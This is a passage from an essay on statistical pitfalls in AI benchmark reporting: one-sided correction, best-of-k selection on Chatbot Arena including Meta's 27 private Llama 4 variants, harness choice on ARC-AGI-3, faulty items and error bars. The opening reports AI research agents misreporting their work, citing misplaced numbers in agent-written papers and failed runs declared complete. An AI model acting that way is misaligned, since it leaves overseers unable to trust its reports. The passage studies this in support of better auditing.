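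Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers in 18 papers written by agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or training run. Searching the files for the reported value is a poor check because it accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misplaced numbers. An auditor has to find out which experiment produced each number. A misplaced number may be a copying mistake, so the four-in-five figure doesn't measure how often agents select results on purpose.

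Agents also misjudge their own progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16 percent of the results that the agents took for improvements beat the best so far, yet the agents built later experiments on 91 percent of them. The pattern was weaker on a chip-design task, where 29 percent of the supposed improvements were real, but so were 20 percent of the results the agents had dismissed, and they built on both kinds about equally often. In a cruder example from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 641 of 849 failed attempts ended with a message that the work was complete.

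*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Reviewers read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code from two research projects, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Two projects are too few to establish how often agents behave well, but the review was far more thorough than reading the finished papers.

Luo and colleagues measured how much such access helps. They asked a language model to spot four kinds of fault in agents' projects, half of which had the fault in question. It was right 51 percent of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent with the logs and code as well. When the fault was selecting favourable test results, it caught 32 percent of cases from the paper alone and 67 percent with the logs and code. It also raised false alarms in about a quarter of the clean projects, with or without the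 logs and code, so a fault it reports is a reason to look further but not proof. The researchers had planted some of the faults, and those may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Correcting errors only while the result looks wrong

An honest team can reach an expected figure without stopping early or retrying if it looks for mistakes only until the result agrees with the forecast. Suppose a team expects a score of 80 percent on 500 items, but the first run gives 76 percent. The team looks for the reason and makes three corrections.

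| Correction | Items that become correct | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accept answers that include units | 7 | 77.4% |
| Repeat items that ran out of time | 6 | 78.6% |
| Accept equivalent fractions | 7 | 80.0% |

Each correction is justified, and the final score matches the forecast exactly. But the team examined only the 120 items that the model had failed, because the original score was below the forecast. If the grader had also wrongly passed 12 of the other 380, a full review would have given 388 correct answers, or 77.6 percent.

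In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured how strongly an iron rod twists when its magnetisation changes. They used the result to calculate a quantity called g, which the physics of the time predicted to be 1. They found a value close to 1, but the correct value is about 2, nearly ten standard errors away. In his lectures for *Physics 403*, the physicist Segev BenZvi suggests that they corrected one disturbance after another and probably stopped when the result agreed with the prediction. This is a guess about how they worked, but their error was large and in the direction of the expected figure.

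Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, examined how well physicists had judged their own errors in measuring constants such as the speed of light. Stated uncertainties shrank over time, but the recommended values sometimes jumped well outside the earlier margins. The recommended speed of light in 1941 was 299,776 ± 4 km/s, about 16 km/s below the modern value. Math Scholar's *Overcoming experimenter bias in scientific research* reproduces their chart of the speed of light through the years.

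Two other cases from Henrion and Fischhoff show why the cause is hard to establish. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was found 15 years later to be off by 0.6 percent, or three standard deviations, because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. That figure is enough to explain the error, without any bias in how he looked for mistakes. In the second case, six measurements of a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, all made before 1973, agreed reasonably well with one another, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has explained the gap from the experimental procedures. The early teams may have shared an unknown error, or they may have stopped checking once they agreed with their predecessors.

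The history of constants shows that physicists were often too confident, but it only suggests that one-sided correction was a reason. BenZvi describes more direct evidence. In a collection of measurements of particle properties, new results scattered around the previously reported value instead of the average of all results. Physicists call this the bandwagon effect. If teams worked independently, new results should not follow the last published figure more closely than the average, although teams that copy one another's methods could also produce some of this pattern.

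### The trace in a change log

An auditor can look for one-sided correction in an evaluation team's change log, a dated list of corrections to its test setup, by first checking whether the changes raised or lowered the score. Errors in test software usually lower it. Crashes, time limits and unreadable answers all count against the model, so fixing them raises the score whether or not anyone has a forecast in mind. Ten independent corrections that all move the score up towards a forecast are therefore only weak evidence of one-sided correction, although this would happen just once in 1,024 cases if errors were equally likely to raise or lower the score. Consistent downward corrections towards a lower forecast are stronger evidence, because they run against the usual direction.

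The timing is more revealing. In the example of the three corrections, the log would show a burst of work while the score was below 80 percent and none after it reached 80.0. An approaching deadline could also explain why the work stopped, so the auditor should compare several benchmarks. If work on each benchmark stopped at a different time, just after the score met its forecast, a deadline is a poor explanation.

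The log should also show which items the team reviewed. Reviewing failed items alone can only raise a score, while reviewing a random sample of passes and failures can raise or lower it. Similarly, if a developer corrects the grader and rescores only its own model, some of that model's lead over the comparison models comes from the correction. An engineer who adjusts a test setup to reproduce an old model's published score can avoid most of these doubts by freezing the setup and recording the date before running the new model.

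Some researchers already publish such records. The code and data for *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, include an itemised list of changes since the paper's first version, with the reason for each, and programs that recalculate 52 of the paper's numbers from the released data. To test for one-sided correction, an auditor would also want the log to include the score before and after each change, the searches that found no error, and the date the team first saw the result. Searches that found nothing are the easiest to leave out, but they are the best sign that a team kept looking after the score agreed with its forecast. A team can also remove the temptation by keeping the score hidden until it has finished its corrections, which physicists call blind analysis.

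## Choosing the best of many variants

Hiding a score until the corrections are finished does not help if a developer has many finished scores and publishes only one. Near the end of a project, a lab usually has several candidate models, trained on slightly different data or with different settings, and must pick one to release. Best-of-k selection means trying k such variants and reporting only the highest score. The published score will be too high on average, even if every run is complete and every answer is graded correctly.

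### How much the best score gains

Suppose several variants all have a true ability of 80 percent on a benchmark of 500 items. The standard error is 1.8 points, so their scores scatter around 80, and the luckiest variant gets the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of two variants exceeds the true ability by 0.56 standard errors on average, the best of ten by 1.54, and the best of 27 by 2.00. A developer who publishes the best score from 27 variants can therefore expect to report about 83.6 percent, which is 3.6 points too high because of luck.

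Variants of one model are rarely independent, because they mostly fail the same questions. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two variants' scores. Each error then has a part shared by all the variants, which accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and a separate part, which accounts for the rest. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the gain from picking the highest. The separate parts have a standard deviation of √(1 − r) standard errors, so the gain is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the variants were independent.

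| Variants tried | Gain in standard errors, r = 0 | Gain in points, r = 0 | Gain in points, r = 0.46 | Gain in points, r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Because of the square root, the correlation has to be very high before the gain disappears. At a correlation of 0.90, almost a third of the gain is left.

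When a single model is run many times and the best run is kept, the runs' scores are highly correlated. In the earlier example, where only 40 of 500 items could change from run to run, two runs have a correlation of 0.875 if the choice of items counts as a source of error. The formula then gives a spread between runs of √0.125 × 1.8, or 0.6 points, which matches the earlier result. The best of 27 runs would gain about 1.3 points.

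Real variants also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true abilities have a standard deviation of one point and the errors are independent, the best of 27 will score about 4.1 points above the family's average. Roughly one point of that lead comes from ability and three from luck. Testing many candidates is a sensible way to find a good one. The developer's only mistake is publishing the score used to pick the winner as if it were a fresh measurement. Testing the chosen model on new items would remove the luck and keep the real improvement.

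### Twenty-seven private versions of Llama 4

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. A 100-point lead predicts a win about 64 percent of the time, and a 10-point lead about 51 percent.

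The method assumes that each score is an unbiased sample of a model's performance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested several unreleased models on the site and published only the one they preferred. They collected about 5,800 votes between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity, and counted each company's private models. Meta had 27, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April. It had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had 10, the small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

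Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model to visitors less often than its competitors. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

Nobody outside Meta and the platform knows the scores of the variants that Meta did not publish, so Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage in other ways, including a simulation of models with an average score of 1,200. They describe its result once as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and once as a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. These can't both describe the same simulation, because testing 20 variants must produce a larger gain than testing 10. By the figures for the best of k, the first result requires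 a standard deviation of 65 points between variants, and the second requires a standard deviation of 27 points.

In the other, a live test, the researchers entered the same small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

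LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and puts the true gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says the margins of error for the two identical models overlap, so their scores are not evidence that the models rank differently.

LMArena's estimate of the size of the effect is better supported. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should gain about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's 11 and far from 100. A 100-point gain would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them, and much of the gain would then be real.

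The objection about overlapping margins is weaker, because best-of-k selection exploits ordinary noise. If the margins on the two copies are the usual 95 percent ones, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models should typically differ by about 12. A gap of 17 is therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena says. But a developer who always kept the higher of two such scores would still gain 6 points on average, and one who kept the highest of 27 would gain about 21, enough to pass several competitors in a crowded part of the ranking.

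LMArena also argues that the bias fades because visitors keep voting after a model's release. It does, but how quickly depends on how many votes the model already has. If the site pools old and new votes, a model with 2,000 lucky votes before release keeps half its original gain after 2,000 fair votes, and a tenth after 18,000. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

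The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say an unstated policy favours a few companies. LMArena replies that its rules have been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Letting every developer test variants would be fairer, but the scores would still be biased. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, with no option to withdraw, and allowing perhaps three variants at a time. A limit of three reduces the expected gain from 2.00 standard errors to 0.85.

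Private testing can also help in a way that doesn't depend on luck, because every entry collects prompts from real visitors. When Singh and colleagues trained models with more data from the site, the models' win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed items and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the site.

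### What became of Llama 4's scores

Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena in early April 2025, but users soon complained that the model they could download was not as good. Meta had adapted the leaderboard version for conversation. In a statement reproduced by the blog Birchtree, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what the platform expected. According to The Decoder, Meta later acknowledged the adaptation, and the ordinary Maverick did much worse when Meta submitted it. Chatbot Arena's operators also confirmed that they had helped Meta with testing before the release, as they had many other developers, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

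Some outsiders had trouble reproducing Meta's results on other benchmarks too. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. A badly configured service can make a model perform worse than it should. In January 2026, however, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to found a company and was critical of Meta's AI work in general, but he had been one of its most senior researchers.

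Picking the best variant separately for each benchmark inflates scores more than picking one variant for all of them. Suppose a developer tests 27 independent, equally good variants on five benchmarks of 500 items each. If it picks the variant with the best average, the average gains 1.6 points, because luck on one benchmark partly cancels out luck on another. If it picks the best variant for each benchmark, every score gains 3.6 points. Each of those five scores is real, but no single variant achieved them all.

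The 27 private variants and the adapted Maverick are separate issues. Meta had the opportunity to select among the variants, but the count doesn't show how much its published score gained. Readers were matching the adapted model's score to the wrong product, which would have misled them even if Meta had tested only one variant.

### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

A reader who sees one model slightly ahead of another usually doesn't know how many private variants the developer tested, and so can't correct for them. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many variants a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence.

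Their calculation starts with a developer's k variants, which they call siblings, and one fixed competitor. Each score is a true ability plus a random error. They scale the errors to variance 1 and let w be the correlation between two siblings' errors and b the correlation between a sibling's error and the competitor's. Part of every error comes from how hard the chosen items happened to be for all models, and subtracting one score from another cancels this part. Each sibling's lead over the competitor therefore has a variance of 2(1 − b), and the published lead is the largest of the k leads.

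The claim to be tested is that no sibling is truly better than the competitor. Among all the ways this could be true, luck produces a large lead most easily when every sibling is exactly as good as the competitor, so Yang and Chen assume that case. The chance that the largest lead, M, exceeds some value m is then

P(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − w))ᵏ]

G is the part of the lead that all the siblings share, with variance 1 + w − 2b, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a given G, the siblings' remaining errors are independent, so the kth power is the chance that all k leads stay below m. Subtracting that power from 1 gives the chance that at least one lead exceeds m, and E averages the result over the possible values of G.

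The published lead passes the test if this chance is at most 5 percent. For a single variant, the lead must be at least 1.64 times its standard error. With 27 variants, the Bonferroni correction, which works for any correlation between them, divides the 5 percent by 27 and raises the requirement to 2.90 standard errors. The requirement is lower if the variants are correlated. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, 27 correlated variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

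Since the correlation between hidden variants is unknown, the result is a curve that gives, for each assumed minimum correlation, the largest number of variants at which the lead still passes. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead passes with up to 17 variants, provided that every pair has at least that correlation, and fails at 27. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tried.

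The assumption has to be about the correlation between the two least similar variants, rather than the average across all pairs. If all the variants but one are near-copies, the average correlation can be high, but the odd one still gives the developer a separate chance of an unusually high score.

### Measuring the correlation on the right score

Yang and Chen show that checking how often variants get the same questions right can give the wrong number for how alike they are. They trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 over all the questions together, but only 0.46 for the score that would decide their rank.

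The ranked score is the plain average of the GSM8K and MMLU scores. GSM8K contains only 8.6 percent of the questions, but it accounts for 91 percent of the random error in the average because a benchmark's sampling variance is inversely proportional to its number of questions. The variants' results had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these correlations by each benchmark's share of the error gives about 0.45, which is close to the measured value. Pooling the questions instead gives a correlation that mostly reflects MMLU.

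The difference matters because best-of-k selection acts on the ranked score. In the table of expected gains, the gain from choosing the best of 27 variants is 1.1 points at a correlation of 0.90 and 2.6 points at 0.46. An auditor who used the pooled correlation of 0.90 would underestimate the gain by more than half.

The 0.46 correlation for the family also depends on the assumption that a new version of MMLU would have new questions from the same 57 subjects. If the subjects could change too, the questions within each one would no longer count as independent evidence. When Yang and Chen repeated the calculation by resampling whole subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. Which figure is right depends on what the score is meant to predict about future tests, and leaderboards rarely include this information.

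The training method also affects the correlation. Yang and Chen trained and measured six families. The typical correlation of the ranked score was between 0.42 and 0.58 in the families trained on example answers, and 0.81 in a family trained on preferences between answers, training that changed the model very little.

### An audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Their data covered 395 models. They compared models at neighbouring ranks and asked whether each lead was good evidence that the higher-ranked developer had a better model. Even without allowing for hidden variants, 391 of the 394 leads failed this test. The typical lead was 0.17 times its standard error.

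This result shows that a reader should ignore most one-place differences, and that hidden selection can change the verdict on only a few leads. It does not show that the developers had selected anything, or that the models were equally good, because most neighbours on a leaderboard of almost 400 models will be nearly tied anyway.

The three that passed were at the top of the ranking. Yang and Chen tested them again with 27 hidden variants, the number documented for Llama 4, and a minimum correlation of 0.56. The third-placed model's lead did not pass this second test. The correlation method did not apply to the second-placed model because it resembled its competitor too closely, but its lead was large enough to pass the Bonferroni correction.

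The leader is ahead by 2.61 standard errors, but the number of hidden variants this lead could survive depends on what the reader assumes. The table below gives that number, first allowing for uncertainty in the estimated correlation with the competitor, and then also for uncertainty in the lead's standard error.

| Assumed minimum correlation between siblings | Variants survived, first adjustment | Variants survived, both adjustments |
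|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 82 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 or more | 100 or more |

With both adjustments, the lead passes the test with 27 variants only if every pair of siblings has a correlation of at least 0.849. Among the public families that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores, the highest minimum correlation was 0.792. They do not conclude that the lead is false, because the variants in a private family could be more alike than those in any public one, or the developer could have tried only a few. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every form of the test with 27 variants, so ordinary leads can remain significant after the correction.

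The most important assumption is that the developer had a fixed set of candidates before it saw any scores. But developers often test a few models, see what scores well, and train the next few accordingly. Each round then builds on the last round's lucky scores and also adapts the models to the benchmark, so the number of variants no longer measures the extent of the search. Yang and Chen exclude this case from their guarantee, and they had no private records to check whether any of the audited developers met the condition. The count of 27 also comes from a different platform, so it is a scenario and not an estimate for these models.

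Leaderboard operators could remove much of the uncertainty by asking each developer to report how many candidates it tried and to provide a record showing that it fixed the list in advance. The number alone would not be enough, because a developer could truthfully report five final candidates after rejecting fifty earlier ones on the same benchmark.

### Choosing among test setups

Developers can also select among ways of testing a single model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent with the same two setups.

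The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, explained the difference for an earlier model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chose to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering.

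| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the columns is more than 35 points at every effort level, far too large and consistent to be luck. The adapted setup also cost less than the standard one at each level, so it did not win by spending more. The two setups measure different abilities, and the formulas for best-of-k selection do not apply to the difference between them. They may apply within the right-hand column, where the six scores average 98.3 percent and the highest, 99.9 percent, did not come from the highest effort level. Some of the 1.6-point difference between the highest score and the average is probably luck from picking the best of six.

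OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent in its opening paragraph without mentioning the setup. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, used the same pair of scores to credit the harness, which is the software around the model. Neither account is quite fair, because the model could not have reached 99.9 percent in the standard setup and the software cannot solve the games without a capable model.

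Disclosing both scores lets readers compare companies under equal conditions and also see what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with its maker's own tools. For the first purpose they can use the standard column, where Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 81.2 percent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. For the second they can use GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score of 100 percent. If OpenAI had published only the adapted result and Anthropic only the standard one, readers would have wrongly ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first under equal conditions. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

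Disclosing an adapted setup doesn't explain how it was chosen. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found it could triple them by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. OpenAI chose those settings after seeing a disappointing result, which is how one-sided correction begins. But it published the change in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so it didn't choose the settings to rescue a later model's score. The settings also have a plausible purpose outside the benchmark, since people who use the model for long tasks want it to remember its work.

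Readers also cannot learn from a disclosed pair how many other setups someone tried, or which benchmarks a company left off its charts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls the charts in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 "somewhat selected", but notes that readers can click through to the rest.

For a test of dangerous abilities, a developer may instead have an incentive to report a low score. A setup that discards the model's reasoning between steps would produce a reassuringly low one. If users can let the model keep its reasoning, that score understates the risk, even if the developer conducted every run honestly.

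### Selecting for a target

Selection can produce an unremarkable score as easily as a record, though a record is easier to suspect. Suppose a developer has promised a score of 80 percent on a 500-item benchmark and has 27 independent variants, each with a true ability of 80 percent. Each variant has a 4.5 percent chance of getting exactly 400 items right, so the chance that at least one does is 71 percent. If their true ability is only 78 percent, the chance is still 48 percent. A developer who publishes the variant closest to the promised score can therefore often report a perfect match, and the published score won't be the highest the developer obtained.

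If the developer only has to reach the target, weaker variants can be enough. A single variant with a true ability of 76 percent scores at least 80 percent about one time in fifty, but at least one of 27 such variants does so 43 percent of the time. The best of the 27 scores 79.8 percent on average, so selection makes up nearly all of the four-point shortfall. Three in four passing scores fall between 80.0 and 80.8 percent, because higher scores are progressively less likely. On 500 new items, the variant that passed would have the same one-in-fifty chance of passing again.

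## Whether the stated precision is possible

A developer who tests one model once, without choosing among results, can still report a score more precisely than the test allows. No number of drops would have justified Lazzarini's seven decimals, because his result also depended on how precisely he measured the rod and the gap between the threads.

Suppose he knew each of them to within 0.1 mm. That is 0.40 percent of a 25 mm rod and 0.33 percent of a 30 mm gap, and either error changes the estimate of π by the same percentage. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

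√(0.40² + 0.33²) = 0.52 percent

This makes π uncertain by 0.016, so even the second decimal is doubtful. To be sure of the sixth decimal, he would have had to know the rod's length to about 4 nanometres, roughly the width of sixteen iron atoms.

| Source of error | Error in π after 3,408 drops | Error in π after 340,800 drops |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the count | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Rod length, 0.1 mm | 0.013 | 0.013 |
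| Gap between threads, 0.1 mm | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.053 | 0.017 |

A reader can draw up a list like this for any measurement and compare the total with the last digit reported. Lazzarini's data supported 3.14 ± 0.05. The total will be too small if the list leaves out an error nobody has measured, such as any tendency of the rod to land lengthwise. His first arrangement gave 3.483, so that error may have been larger than all the others.

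Extra digits mislead only readers who mistake them for precision. They do no harm if the report also gives the error, and a granularity check requires them.

### Faulty questions

Errors in a benchmark's questions and answer key limit the precision of its scores, much as Lazzarini's ruler limited the precision of his estimate of pi. Suppose that 25 of 500 items are faulty and nobody knows which. A model marked correct on 400 items may have got credit for all 25 or for none, so its score on the 475 sound items could be anything from 78.9 to 84.2 percent, and running the model more times would not narrow that range.

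Rereading thousands of questions is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, instead looked for faulty items in the pattern of right and wrong answers from many models. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the answers reveal about ability, the chance that a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty z must be

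1/(1 + e^(z − θ))

This is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It assumes that a more able AI model has a better chance on every item, so models that solve one item should be more likely to solve any other. An item that strong models miss and weak models solve breaks this pattern, often because its answer key is wrong.

Truong and colleagues measured the pattern with the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a result is right when an underlying continuous quantity reaches a pass mark, and estimates how strongly two such quantities correlate. They used each item's average correlation with all the others to pick the 50 most suspicious items on each of nine benchmarks, then gave these to reviewers, most of them specialists. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50, or 84 percent. This percentage covers only flagged items,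 so it doesn't estimate how much of the whole benchmark is faulty.

Many of the faults were in the grading. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has a question about popsicles and ice cream whose answer is seven dollars, and the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three in a Thai exam. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked in slang for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

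An earlier review had marked 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions in this study (8.8 percent) as invalid, although a summary from Stanford gives 5 percent. Revising the benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

The method cannot flag a question that every model fails, because the answers then contain no variation to correlate. It also works less well when the models are similar, so Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method can flag a sound question if it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark does not, so someone has to read each flagged question before removing it.

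### The usual error bar

Even with a perfect answer key, a score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a large imaginary pool. For a score s on n right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is then

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for a score of 80 percent on 500 items. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

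The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. A pair increases the error if the model did better than average on both questions or worse on both. If the model gets either every question in a group right or every question wrong, each group counts as a single question.

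Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both versions for three benchmarks using the company's models. The last column below shows the result as the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Uncorrected error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
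| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

So the benchmark with the most questions is not always the most precise. The correction is old, and *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies it to evaluation results.

Repeated runs can lead to a similar mistake. The earlier model has an even chance on 40 of 500 items and never varies on the rest. Ten runs give 5,000 answers, and someone who put n = 5,000 into the formula, counting ten answers to the same question as ten separate questions, would report a standard error of 0.6 points. The extra runs remove most of the variation on the 40 uncertain items but none of the variation that comes from the choice of items, so the standard error actually falls only from 1.8 points to 1.7.

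The usual interval becomes unreliable when a test has few questions. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the figure of 1.96 for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models whose true ability they knew. At 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true ability 92.5 percent of the time. This modest shortfall grows with fewer questions, and at scores of 0 or 100 percent the interval has zero width.

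Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs between

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 500 | 76.5% to 83.5% | 76.3% to 83.3% |
| 24 of 30 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |

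The last row matters most for safety tests. A model that fails 50 different dangerous tasks may still succeed at about 7 percent of such tasks, but the usual formula gives 0 percent with an error of zero.

### Graders and prompts

None of these formulas covers the choice of grader or the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the effects of both by varying them. For a safety test, he took 141 answers that four AI models had given to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. He had three other AI models judge whether each answer was safe, using five wordings of the grading prompt.

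A statistical model then split the variance of the overall safety score into components. An interaction in the table is an effect that depends on a combination of factors. Judges may be equally strict on average, for example, but disagree about particular answers.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8% | More judges |
| Items | 20.8% | More items |
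| Item–judge interaction | 16.7% | More items or more judges |
| Prompt–judge interaction | 12.4% | More wordings or more judges |
| Everything else | 6.3% | – |

With N items, V wordings and M judges, the main part of the variance is

σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item)/N + σ²(item–judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt–judge)/(VM)

The first and last terms do not contain N, so with a single judge and wording they stay the same size however many items the developer adds, just as dropping the rod more often does not reduce the error in its length. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent for nine times the cost. Running every combination eight times would cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only another 5 percent.

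In this test and another on political texts, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small, so the error bars should have been about two to three times as wide. More data can make the intervals less reliable. Messing had AI judges score comparisons between models from Chatbot Arena. With one judge and one wording, the 95 percent intervals worked reasonably well for 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 they contained the true value only 78 percent of the time because they had narrowed around one judge's opinion. The "true value" is the average over all of Messing's judges and wordings, so the test measures consistency, not whether the judges were right.

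The problem is much smaller when answers are graded against a fixed key. On MMLU, the choice of items accounted for about 80 percent of the variance and the prompt wording for 2.7 percent. But Messing left out a fifth wording, which did not ask for a letter and led to many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70 percent. He had a good reason to exclude it, since it changed the answer format. Still, the size of a prompt effect depends heavily on which prompts the researcher considers reasonable.

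The safety results also come from only three judges, a small sample for estimating how much judges in general disagree. When Messing removed each judge in turn, the three judge-related components still made up 68 to 83 percent of the variance. The organisation that publishes AILuminate paid his salary for the work, and he has accepted a job at Google DeepMind.

Some leaderboards report intervals narrower than even the basic formula would give, because they measure only the variation between repeated runs. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, are of this kind, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the surrounding software, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped. The published intervals correctly show how much a score would change on the same tasks with the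 same software, but they are too narrow for choosing a model for other work. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says that resampling attempts on fixed problems can give "overly tight confidence intervals".

### The Chinchilla intervals

A reader can also turn the standard-error formula round and ask how many independent questions a stated error would require:

n = s(1 − s)/SE²

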